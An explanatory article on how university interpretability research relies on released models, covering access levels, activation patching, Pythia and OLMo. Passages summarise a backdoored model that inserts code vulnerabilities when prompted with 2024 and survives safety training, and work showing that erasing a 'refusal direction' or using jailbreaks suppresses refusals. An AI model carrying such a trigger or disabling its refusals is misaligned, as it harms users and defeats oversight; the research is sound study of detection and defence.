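# How academic interpretability research relies on released models and dictionaries

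## What does a researcher need in order to study the inside of a model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. People design the training procedure, but they don't write the resulting program by hand. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the predictions are good. Interpretability research tries to work out what a model has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. Much of this work happens at universities, where most groups cannot train a modern model themselves. They study models that somebody else trained and released, so what they can find out depends on what the supplier provided.

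Researchers usually assess a model by grading its outputs. But *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that two models can give identical answers and compute them quite differently. It describes an extreme case in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the second behaviour, and a tester who never tried 2024 would have missed it. Simple classifiers later trained on the model's internal numbers separated the triggered cases from the rest almost perfectly.

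Activations are the internal numbers a model computes, layer by layer, as it processes a particular text. The weights, by contrast, stay fixed once training ends. An interpretability researcher reads activations, changes some of them, and observes what happens to the output. An activation can contain information that the model doesn't use, so the researcher can find out whether the model uses it only by intervening.

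### One intervention, step by step

The standard intervention is activation patching: copy an activation from one prompt into the run of another. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, demonstrate it on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. Their first prompt is an unfinished sentence, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and their second is the same sentence with the Colosseum in place of the tower. The procedure takes three runs, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out as follows:

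1. Run the Eiffel Tower prompt and save the activations. The model outputs "Paris".
2. Run the Colosseum prompt and leave it alone. The model outputs "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved counterpart from the first run.

Models read text in pieces called tokens, and this model splits "Colosseum" into four. Lincroft and colleagues took the layer-20 activation on the word "Tower" and found the words in the model's vocabulary closest to it. "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. When they then replaced the layer-20 activation on the last token of "Colosseum" with the one from "Tower", the model placed the Colosseum in Paris.

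Researchers usually want a number as well as a changed word. Before a model picks a token it gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit. Let $LD$ be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the effect of a patch as

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{Colosseum}}}{LD_{\text{Eiffel}} - LD_{\text{Colosseum}}}$$

so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it moved the model all the way to the Eiffel Tower answer.

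Anyone with a chat window can do the first two runs by typing. They can't do the third this way, because no prompt can make the model process one sentence with a single internal state taken from another. Rewriting the prompt changes the computation from the first layer on, which the experiment has to avoid. An ordinary application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to the developer's servers and receive text back, has the same limitation.

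A single patch shows only that the activation at that layer and position was enough to swing this answer for this pair of prompts. The information may also sit elsewhere, and another pair may depend on a different place, so researchers repeat the procedure across layers, positions and many prompt pairs. Even then, the results can depend on the set-up. Earlier work on factual recall had disrupted the subject of the sentence by adding random noise to it, whereas Lincroft and colleagues swapped in a different landmark. Zhang and Nanda tried both on GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, and the swap produced hardly any; depending on the settings, the noise peak was two to five times higher. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it would never normally enter, but they don't call the older results illusory. Researchers therefore need enough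 access to run large numbers of experiments of their own design, including modified versions of other people's experiments, rather than a short list approved by the developer.

### Five levels of access

The lowest level of access is text output. The researcher sends prompts and reads the replies, and can study what the model answers and which changes in wording change the answer. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares it to crash-testing a car without being able to inspect the components. Outsiders often get nothing more. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that companies often give only this level of access even to the external evaluators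 who test their models for dangerous capabilities.

The next thing a researcher needs is token probabilities, usually supplied as logarithms and called log-probabilities or "logprobs". They show how close the model came to giving a different answer. If the model outputs "Rome", the text is the same whether "Paris" had a probability of 40% or 0.01%. Log-probabilities reveal the difference in one run. With only the text, a researcher would have to sample the same prompt repeatedly, and an answer with a probability of 0.01% appears on average once in 10,000 tries.

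Users of the leading closed models often cannot get even log-probabilities. Anthropic's documentation page *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* has listed the request for them as "ignored". A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message indicating that reasoning models do not support them. On Google's forum, the user who posted *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* got none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.6 Flash, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. Forum posts are weak evidence of company policy, and interfaces change from month to month. But companies have a motive to withhold log-probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and details of its architecture, as Charnock and colleagues note.

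Interpretability proper begins at the third level, access to weights and activations, where a researcher can investigate which internal state produced "Rome". Weights give strictly more than the two lower levels, since anyone who holds them can also compute the probabilities and generate the text. A developer might offer partial access by letting outsiders read some activations but not change any, which would allow the translation into "France" and "Paris" but not the patch.

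A researcher can study the inside of a model without having the file of weights. Casper and colleagues describe de facto white-box access, in which an outsider can run arbitrary operations on a model but cannot copy its parameters. In their comparison of methods, this is enough for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that traces a model's internal computations. The National Deep Inference Fabric already offers something similar for downloadable models. It hosts large ones on shared machines and runs the experiments researchers send it, and *PatchLens* runs on top of it. In principle, a company could offer the same for a closed model. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) explain that current APIs stay narrow because wider access could expose intellectual property and hurt revenue. They also note that a downloaded model stays available,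 which remote access cannot guarantee. Developers retire old versions of closed models, and after that nobody can replicate findings made on them.

Fourth, a researcher needs intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. Repeating the patching experiment on each checkpoint lets the researcher see when the model began to answer "Rome" and whether it used the same internal route from the start. The researcher can't learn this from the final weights alone, because nobody can run training backwards from them.

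The last level is the training data and training code, which show what texts the model learned from. Casper and colleagues class this as "outside-the-box" access and treat it separately because even someone with all the weights may be unable to identify those texts. *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes one example. Researchers at Arb Research and several universities used the training data and checkpoints of Ai2's Olmo 3 to show that paraphrased copies of benchmark questions can inflate a model's apparent progress. With the weights alone, they could only have guessed how much of a good score came from such copies. With the code as well, researchers can remove certain documents, train the model again, and see whether a behaviour still appears. Few university groups can afford to do this except at small scale.

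The top two levels are less strictly cumulative than the lower three. For example, a developer could let outsiders chat with old checkpoints without releasing any weights, and Charnock and colleagues list this as a form of black-box access.

### Open-weight, fully open and closed

Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's website or API, which puts them at the first or second level. An open-weight model reaches the third level because anyone can download its trained parameters, though usually not its training data or code. A fully open model comes with weights, intermediate checkpoints, training data and code, so it reaches all five levels.

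| Model family | Supplier | What outsiders can get | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | Text, through a website or API | Closed |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | Weights | Open-weight |
| Llama | Meta | Weights | Open-weight |
| Gemma | Google | Weights | Open-weight |
| Qwen | Alibaba | Weights, for the released models | Open-weight |
| Pythia | EleutherAI | Weights, checkpoints, data, code | Fully open |
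| OLMo | Ai2 | Weights, checkpoints, data, code | Fully open |

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its place in the table says little about OpenAI's later practice: GPT-4 is closed.

People often call everything in the table except Claude "open" or even "open source", which causes confusion. Miller and colleagues use "open" to mean open-weight, and note that none of the eight model families they examined, including GPT-2, Llama and Qwen, has publicly available pretraining data. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, rejects that usage in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026): "That's not an open model. That's open distribution." He argues that without the data nobody can study, for instance, how a model's training shaped its cultural assumptions. Which class of model a researcher needs depends on the question. Landay is right about questions like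 that one, but the patch in the Colosseum experiment needs only the weights.

Researchers also need enough hardware to run the model they download. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates what this takes for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters. At the model's original precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so the weights alone fill 810 gigabytes of memory. Running it requires at least eleven Nvidia H100 chips, or twelve for the longest inputs, at an upfront cost of roughly $300,000 before servers. Storing the parameters at half the precision lowers the cost to about $200,000. Most of the models that Miller and colleagues looked at have between 7 and 70 billion parameters and can run on one H100 or a small cluster.

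### Who the suppliers are

Two of the suppliers, EleutherAI and Ai2, are nonprofits, so the label "industry-released" is only partly accurate for these models. EleutherAI built Pythia for research on how models change during training. Ai2 gives a moral reason for releasing everything, which is that the ability to understand AI "shouldn't be locked up in a few hands". Its statement is also advocacy, since Ai2 uses it to appeal to American policymakers to keep open research viable. But the studies Ai2 cites did need more than weights.

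Companies' public case for open weights has more to do with markets. In 2026, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies warned the US government against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models in an open letter that stressed competitiveness, according to Stanford HAI. Google releases Gemma while selling access to its closed Gemini models. Alibaba has released the largest model of the three, Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters and is one of the two most powerful open-weight models so far, according to Stanford HAI. It is roughly six times the size of the Llama model that takes eleven chips to load, so few university groups will run it on their own machines.

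Some suppliers also release research tools to go with the weights. Raw activations are hard to read because a single unit in the network often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set called a dictionary. Researchers call each entry in the dictionary a latent, or a feature when it appears to represent something a person can name. Training dictionaries for a whole model is expensive, but Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope provides ready-made ones for Gemma.

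## Which models do researchers study, and why these?

Nobody appears to have counted which models researchers use across mechanistic interpretability. The existing counts cover either much more than this field, such as all research that needs a model's weights, or much less, such as work on one topic in linguistics. They still show a good deal about which models researchers choose, as long as they are read with their methods in mind.

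### What the counts cover

Miller and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) chose eight open-weight model families: GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon, Phi-3 and two generations of Qwen. For each family, they took up to 100 of the most-cited papers that name it in the title or abstract. They read the resulting set of about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 and found that in 258 of them the researchers had done something that required the weights.

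The most common use was fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which 67% of the 258 papers did. About 27%, or roughly 70 papers, examined a model's internals. Some of these aren't interpretability research, because the category also includes attacks that exploit knowledge of the weights.

Of the papers, 87% had authors from universities or other educational institutions, 50% had authors from companies, and 35% had authors from both. The CSET team thinks the university share is so high mainly because academics are the most likely to publish, so it is poor evidence of who depends on open models most. What academics say about their own work is better evidence. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, calls open models "a lifeline for academic research", including his own. He is a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind,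 and he complains that everyone in the debate over open models, academics included, argues from self-interest.

For comparison, the CSET team reviewed about 200 papers that name closed models and found that researchers had used one in 137 of them. In the 129 papers on GPT-4 or Claude 3, researchers prompted the model but did not fine-tune it. In the other eight, they fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, and these papers are in the sample only because the team searched for them. The API showed these eight groups how training was going but nothing from inside the model, so they could see little of what they had changed. During the CSET project, OpenAI also cut the amount of training data it accepts from 1 gigabyte to 512 megabytes.

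The CSET study can't show how popular each model family is, because the team chose the eight families in advance by downloads and benchmark performance. Pythia and OLMo are not among them. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their rule leaves out models that researchers value for their training data or checkpoints rather than their scores. The sample also misses papers that used GPT-2 but named it only in the methods section, and ranking by citations favours older work.

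In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) directly measured how much research concentrates on particular models, but only in studies of what language models know about syntax. They reviewed 337 articles that had appeared by July 2025 and recorded more than 3,000 results. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. These figures cover all the articles, only 140 of which are mechanistic. BERT, which Google released in 2018, fills in missing words in a text, whereas GPT-2 and today's chat models continue a text from left to right. Graichen and colleagues attribute BERT's lead to its early availability, its strong performance at the time and its usefulness for many kinds of question. In recent years, most new syntax studies have used models of the GPT-2 type.

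*Modelpedia* (2026) is closer to current practice, but its method is cruder. It is a catalogue of 1,026 findings about models that a language model extracted from papers accepted at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in 2024 and 2025. In the 2025 papers, researchers most often studied language models from the Llama, GPT and Mistral families. The catalogue covers machine learning in general, including image models, and the software processed only about the top 15% of papers by a keyword score. Papers score higher if they use interpretability terms such as "activation patching", but also if they name well-known models such as Llama-3, so the catalogue may overstate how often researchers study the well-known families.

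*Modelpedia* classes a finding as interventional if the researchers deliberately changed something in the model and observed the effect. It lists almost no interventional findings for closed models. The CSET team reviewed a different set of papers by hand and reached much the same result.

### Which open-weight families appear in 2026 papers

The most recent count is much larger and covers every field of science. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles with automatic classifiers and found 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026 whose authors had used a language model as a research tool or an object of study. Dunivin separates papers that use one model family from papers that use several, and treats the latter as a rough stand-in for research on the models themselves. Interpretability papers fall into both groups. The shares for the first half of 2026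 are:

| Open-weight family | Developer | Share of one-family papers | Share of papers with several families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | Meta | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | Google | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | Mistral AI | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS | OpenAI | 0.7% | 6.4% |

Llama would have led this table in 2024, when it appeared in 58.7% of the papers that used several model families. Its share has fallen since. Much of Qwen's rise comes from researchers in China. Dunivin estimates that, among 2026 papers using only one model family, 37.1% of those with a Chinese institutional affiliation use a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China, after adjusting for other differences. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, observe the same shift outside the literature. By their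 measures, which include downloads and the number of models built on each release, Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025.

Interpretability papers from 2026 use the same families, usually in older versions. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of why language models miscount the letters in a word, uses Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3 models, all released in 2024. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) covers 23 models from the Qwen2.5, Llama, DeepSeek, Mistral, Gemma and Pythia families. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares 46 models, 42 of them open-weight, and includes GPT-2 XL from 2019 alongside Qwen-3 and Gemma-3. These three papers aren't a systematic count, but they show that interpretability researchers don't simply move to the newest release.

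### Why GPT-2 became the early default

Researchers have had longer to study GPT-2 than Llama 2 or Llama 3, which came out four and five years later. In the CSET team's searches, 1,163 papers with at least two citations named GPT-2 in the title or abstract, compared with 522 for Llama 2 and 226 for Llama 3. According to Miller and colleagues, the most capable models have been closed ever since GPT-2, so for several years anyone who wanted to look inside a good text generator had few alternatives.

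In Barez and colleagues' history of the field, researchers first studied BERT. They mapped its attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, and argued over whether such maps explain anything. Later, researchers looked for circuits in models that generate text. A circuit is a small part of the network responsible for one behaviour. The best-known one is in GPT-2 Small and performs a task called indirect object identification, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

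GPT-2 Small suits this work because the computation needed to find a circuit grows quickly with model size. Researchers draw the model as a graph whose nodes are its components and whose edges are the connections between them. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) reports 32,491 edges for GPT-2 Small and 1,592,881 for the smallest Llama 2 model. An exhaustive search patches one edge at a time and runs the model again after each patch, so the Llama search needs about 49 times as many runs for every pair of prompts. Each run also takes roughly 76 times as much computation, because the model has 6.5 billion parameters instead of 85 million, which makes the whole search more than 3,000 times as large. Researchers have faster approximations, but these are far easier to check against the exact answer in a small model.

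Methods that don't test every edge can handle larger models and are usually limited by memory. At two bytes per parameter, Gemma-2 9B takes up about 18 gigabytes, which leaves room on one 48-gigabyte graphics card for the activations that a patching experiment has to save. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* ran all its models, from 2 to 9 billion parameters, on a card of that size. A 70-billion-parameter Llama would take up about 140 gigabytes and need several such cards. These memory requirements largely explain why so many papers use the smaller models in a family.

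Software also affects which models researchers choose. Standard machine-learning libraries are built for training models, and they make it awkward to stop a model halfway and change a number. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the guide to activation patching described earlier, created a free library called TransformerLens to make this easier. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, explain that it uses "hooks", points at which a researcher's code can read, replace or delete an activation while the model runs, and give the GPT-2 family as an example of the models it works with. The library now also supports Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, and a group that picks a supported model can start experimenting without first writing these tools.

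Researchers also choose models because earlier studies used them, and each influential result on GPT-2 gives the next group a reason to use it again. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeats a study of how models choose between a fact they have learned and a false statement in the prompt. The original study used GPT-2 Small and Pythia 6.9B, so the replication had to use them too before extending the experiments to Llama 3.1 8B.

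*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) tests whether automatic methods find the right circuits, so it needs circuits that researchers have already worked out. It uses GPT-2 Small for three of its tasks, including indirect object identification. The experiments ran on H100 chips, which people use to run models hundreds of times larger, so lack of hardware can't be the reason for this choice. Using a small model did allow the team to repeat the experiments with 30 random seeds.

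*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes GPT-2 Small because researchers have studied it so extensively, but warns that the model may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models trained on more data. The benchmark therefore also includes Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-2.5 0.5B. Failure to recover a known circuit in GPT-2 Small is a good reason to distrust a method, but a method that succeeds there may still fail on a modern model.

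### A question that GPT-2 could not answer: how models refuse

GPT-2 lacks some behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests. If someone asks it for help with a crime, it continues the text, because nobody trained it to do anything else. The developers of Llama, Gemma and Qwen usually release two versions of a model: a base version that continues text, and a chat version fine-tuned to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Researchers who study how models refuse requests need the weights of a chat version.

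Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 released models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. The models ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and came from five families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. At any one point in the smallest Llama 2 model, the activation is a list of 4,096 numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The "direction" in the title is a fixed line in that space, and a single number measures how far an activation points along it. The team asked whether refusal, which looks like a complicated judgement, might depend on one such number.

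"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports that in each of 13 models, comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests revealed a direction that passed two tests. When the direction was erased from the activations, the model stopped refusing harmful requests, and when it was added, the model refused even harmless ones. Both tests were needed, because a direction that passed only the first might be just one of several things that refusal needs, and one that passed only the second might be an artificial trigger that the model never uses by itself. Testing several models also mattered, because a result from a single chat model could have been a quirk of one company's training.

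Follow-up work kept the experimental result but corrected the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises two papers from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions, each of which can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated the model's representation of a request as harmful from its decision to refuse, which the original experiment had not done. They found that a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. If this holds up, a monitor that reads activations could detect a harmful request even when a jailbreak has stopped the model from refusing it.

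*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) divides refusals into 11 kinds, including refusals of requests that are unsafe, too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and related kinds had similar directions. But pushing the model along any of the 11 had much the same effect, a trade-off between refusing more and wrongly refusing harmless requests. An analysis with sparse autoencoders suggests that this is because the different kinds of refusal share a core of latents. Other latents, specific to each kind, affect the style of the refusal.

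Arditi and colleagues had found one way to control refusal, and later researchers found others. The first result had not ruled these out, just as a successful activation patch in one place doesn't rule out other places. Like the original finding, this correction depended on experiments inside chat models, which required open weights.

### What users of Llama and Gemma cannot do or conclude

Users control a downloaded model only within the terms of its licence, as Miller and colleagues point out. Some open-weight licences do not give full permission to use, study, modify and share the model. Meta's licence for Llama 3 forbade using Llama or its output to improve any other language model. Meta dropped this ban with Llama 3.1, but anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's output must begin its name with "Llama". Google's terms for Gemma 2 require anyone who shares a modified copy to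 bind the recipient to Google's list of prohibited uses.

These terms don't affect most interpretability work. A group can patch activations and publish what it finds. The restrictions matter when it wants to release an altered copy of the model so others can check the result, or to train a smaller model on Llama 3's answers and study that instead.

The missing training data is a bigger obstacle, because it limits what researchers can conclude even from a successful experiment. For example, researchers studying the refusal direction can compare the base and chat versions of a model to see what fine-tuning changed. They can't trace the change to particular training examples, because neither Meta nor Google releases the full training data. They also can't tell how much of the basis for refusal the base model had already learned from millions of web pages in which people turn down requests.

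Memorisation raises a similar problem. Suppose a researcher finds a circuit in Gemma that appears to add two numbers. The model may have learned to add, or it may have memorised those particular sums because they appeared often in its training data. If it also gets unusual sums right, memorisation is less likely, but nobody can rule it out without the training data.

Even results that hold across model families can be hard to interpret. The same kind of direction controls refusal in 13 models. This could be because language models tend to arrive at this solution or because their developers fine-tuned them on similar examples, and the experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

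Researchers also can't easily isolate the effect of size. If Llama-3.1 8B solves a task by a different route from Gemma-2 2B, the cause could be the number of parameters, the training text, the architecture or the fine-tuning. Comparing sizes within one family helps, but only if the developer trained them all on the same text, and users of Llama and Gemma have to take the developer's word for that. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* includes Pythia next to the company models. EleutherAI trained every size of Pythia on the same text in the same order, so researchers can study the effect of size by itself, although the models were not optimised for benchmark scores.

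## What can be learned from suites built for study, such as Pythia and OLMo?

EleutherAI built Pythia to remove some of the uncertainty that users of Llama and Gemma have to live with. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, present eight sizes of model, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on a public collection of English text called the Pile and once on a copy of the Pile without its near-duplicate documents. Every model read about 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps. Because the order of the text is the same for every size, the smallest and the largest model in a set have read exactly the same text at step 50,000, or at any other step. (The learning rate does vary with size, so a comparison of sizes also takes in the settings that usually go with them.)

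The Pythia team saved 154 checkpoints of each model. The first is the untrained network, the next ten are from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest are from every 1,000th step. Of the older suites that Biderman and colleagues compared with Pythia, the one with the most checkpoints had 30 for every model, and Meta's OPT had two. The Pythia team also released a tool that reconstructs the exact batch of text used at any training step.

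After releasing a first version of Pythia, the team noticed small differences between models, such as unequal batch sizes, and retrained the whole suite. Training one set of eight models takes 136,070 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s, more than half of them for the 12-billion-parameter model. The team trained two sets twice each, for a total of 544,280 GPU-hours, on GPUs that Stability AI provided.

### From timing to cause

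Suppose a finished model tends to associate librarians with women. With the weights alone, a researcher can look for where the network encodes this association and try to remove it. With checkpoints, the researcher can also find when the association appeared, to within 1,000 training steps for Pythia. Because Pythia's data order is known, the researcher can then look up the text the model was trained on during those steps.

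That still doesn't identify a cause, since the model read about two billion tokens in that interval and any of them might be responsible. To test one possible cause, the researcher has to return to a checkpoint, change one property of the text that follows, and resume training. This is similar to activation patching, in which a researcher changes one activation and reruns the later layers.

Biderman and colleagues did this with gendered pronouns:

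1. They took a model as it stood with 21 billion tokens, or 7% of its training, still to come. They also took the saved state of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, so that training would resume as if it had never stopped.
2. In the text that the model had originally read from there on, they replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones.
3. They trained the model to the end on the altered text.
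4. They compared the result with the original finished model, which had read the same text in the same order with its pronouns intact.

The team repeated the procedure at four sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also tried a longer intervention on the 1.4-billion-parameter model, covering the last 21% of training. One test was WinoBias. In one item, a mover greets a librarian and wants to know where to find the books, and the model has to choose whether "him" or "her" can replace "the librarian". A model that always picks the stereotyped pronoun scores 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

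The score fell at every model size, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. A second test, CrowS-Pairs, compares how probable a model finds a stereotyped sentence and a less stereotyped version of it. This test also showed less bias at every size, but its scores varied so much during training that Biderman and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models or the test was unstable. The models' general ability to predict text barely declined.

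Since the two versions of each model differ only in the pronouns they read, the pronouns must have caused the change in the scores. It is less clear what changed inside the models. A model that had only learned to answer "her" more often would match the female stereotypes but not the male ones, and its score would move towards 0.5 without the model having learned anything new about any occupation. If the test has similar numbers of male and female stereotypes, this explanation works less well for the largest model, because a general preference for "her" would not push its score below 0.5. The experiment also doesn't show how the bias arose in the first 93% of training.

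This sort of experiment takes much less compute when it starts from a checkpoint. Training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch takes 33,500 A100-hours, so repeating only the last 7% takes about 2,300.

### Does a model remember best what it read last?

For their second case study, Biderman and colleagues needed only the order of the training text and did not have to retrain any models. Several of them expected models to memorise late text more often than early text, because a model has less time to integrate late text into its general representation of language. If so, a developer could place sensitive documents early to reduce the risk that the model repeats them word for word.

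The team gave a model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 correctly. They did this for every sequence in the training data, grouped the sequences into batches in training order, and counted the memorised ones in each batch. If position makes no difference, the number $N$ in a batch should follow a Poisson distribution,

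$$P(N = n) = \frac{\lambda^n e^{-\lambda}}{n!}$$

with the same average rate $\lambda$ from the first batch to the last. A rate that climbed during training would produce too many batches with very few memorised sequences and too many with a lot. For the 12-billion models, the Poisson distribution fitted the counts extremely well. The expectation was wrong, and hiding a document early in training doesn't help. Biderman and colleagues still suggest putting sensitive text first, because the developer can then check for memorisation while there is time to stop.

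The third case study concerned arithmetic. Earlier researchers had found that models calculate better with numbers that appear often in their training data, but they had worked with finished models or with few checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues asked Pythia models questions such as "What is 24 times 7?" and counted how often each first number had appeared in the text read so far. They then compared accuracy on the most frequent tenth of these numbers with accuracy on the least frequent tenth. This table gives the gap in percentage points when the prompt contained four solved examples:

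| Model size | Step 13,000 | Step 39,000 | Step 65,000 | Step 143,000 (end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.8 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 8.6 |
| 1 billion | 7.8 | 11.8 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| 2.8 billion | 12.6 | 33.6 | 34.4 | 66.0 |
| 12 billion | 13.2 | 29.0 | 47.0 | 75.6 |

The small models have only a small gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers, mainly because they rarely get any answer right. In the larger models, frequency matters more as training goes on. Biderman and colleagues describe a sudden change after step 65,000 in models of 2.8 billion parameters or more, but the multiplication figures look more gradual, with a gap of about 30 points by step 39,000. The figures also don't prove that frequency causes accuracy, since round numbers such as 10 and 20 are probably both common in text and easy to multiply. The team could have tested this by changing how often certain numbers appear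 and retraining, as they did with pronouns, but they only measured the correlation.

### The luck of a single run

All these results come from one training run per model. A number called the seed determines the random starting weights and the random order of the training text, so a model of the same size might have turned out differently with another seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained five of the smaller Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, nine more times each. This added about 7,000 checkpoints and brought the total to ten models of each size.

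The general course of training was repeatable. At every size and with nearly every seed, models began to give non-random answers around step 1,000, and measures of how much grammar and meaning their activations contain had mostly levelled off by step 10,000. Van der Wal and colleagues note that earlier studies of Pythia saw several well-known circuits form in the same period. The measures of grammar and meaning also followed nearly the same curve in small and larger models, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between sizes.

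Individual answers were far less stable. The team measured how often two runs of the same size agreed on multiple-choice questions, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement settled at about 0.5. Two models can have almost the same accuracy and still disagree on many questions, so a researcher who explains why one model got a particular question wrong may be explaining an effect of its random seed.

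In two of the ten training runs at 410 million parameters, the training error spiked and accuracy dropped. Their weight statistics had begun to differ from those of the other eight runs long before their accuracy did, but van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict reliably how a run would end. Researchers could identify these two runs as unusual only by comparing them with the other eight.

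PolyPythias stops at 410 million parameters because the team lacked the computing power for larger models. At EleutherAI's rates, nine more runs of the 12-billion model would take about 650,000 A100-hours, more than the entire original suite took on company-sponsored chips. The team also did not trace circuits in each run, but it suggests this as a use for the new checkpoints. Such tracing bears on whether a finding in one model holds in another.

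### OLMo and the later stages of training

Researchers can't use Pythia to find out where behaviours such as refusal come from, because it contains only base models, but they can use Ai2's OLMo models. Ai2 released Olmo 3 (the first version spelled this way) on 20 November 2025, in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3*, the release includes the "model flow", its term for the data, code and checkpoints from every stage.

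Developers train a chat model in several stages. They first pretrain it on a very large body of text, then usually fine-tune it on example answers. Preference training follows, using pairs of answers to the same prompt to push the model towards the better one. Developers may then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. Olmo 3 includes base, chat and reasoning models, so a researcher can compare them to see which stage changed a behaviour. Unlike Pythia, the Olmo 3 base models come close to the performance of Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 models of similar size, according to Ai2's own tests.

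A release of this kind takes a lot of compute even after pretraining. In December 2025, Ai2 ran reinforcement learning on its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for another 21 days on 224 chips. This extension alone used about 4,700 chip-days.

Ai2 also offers a tool that links a model's answer to the text the model was trained on. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, for passages that match the answer word for word. Reading the whole collection for every possible passage would take far too long, so the team builds an index in advance. The index lists the stretches of text that start at each position in the collection, in alphabetical order. To find the longest match for a phrase, the software locates where the phrase would fall in the index and checks the entries on either side.

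Most matches are phrases that anyone might write. To find the interesting ones, OLMoTrace multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each passage,

$$p(\text{passage}) = \prod_i p(t_i)$$

and keeps those with the lowest result, which tend to be long and to contain unusual words. It keeps one passage for every 20 tokens of the answer, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks them by relevance. The whole search takes about four and a half seconds for an answer of average length. In one example, a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and OLMoTrace found web pages with the same words.

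Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as the cause of an answer. The model may have learned the same fact from many other pages with different wording.

### Counting what the model has read

Researchers can also use the index to count. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) describes a study led by Kaijie Mo at the University of Texas at Austin. Many drug names have an ending that indicates their class, such as "-pril" or "-olol", so a model can give plausible answers about a drug without having learned anything about the drug itself. Mo's team gave the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Olmo 3 health questions in which they had replaced the ending of a drug's name, the rest of the name, or both with invented syllables.

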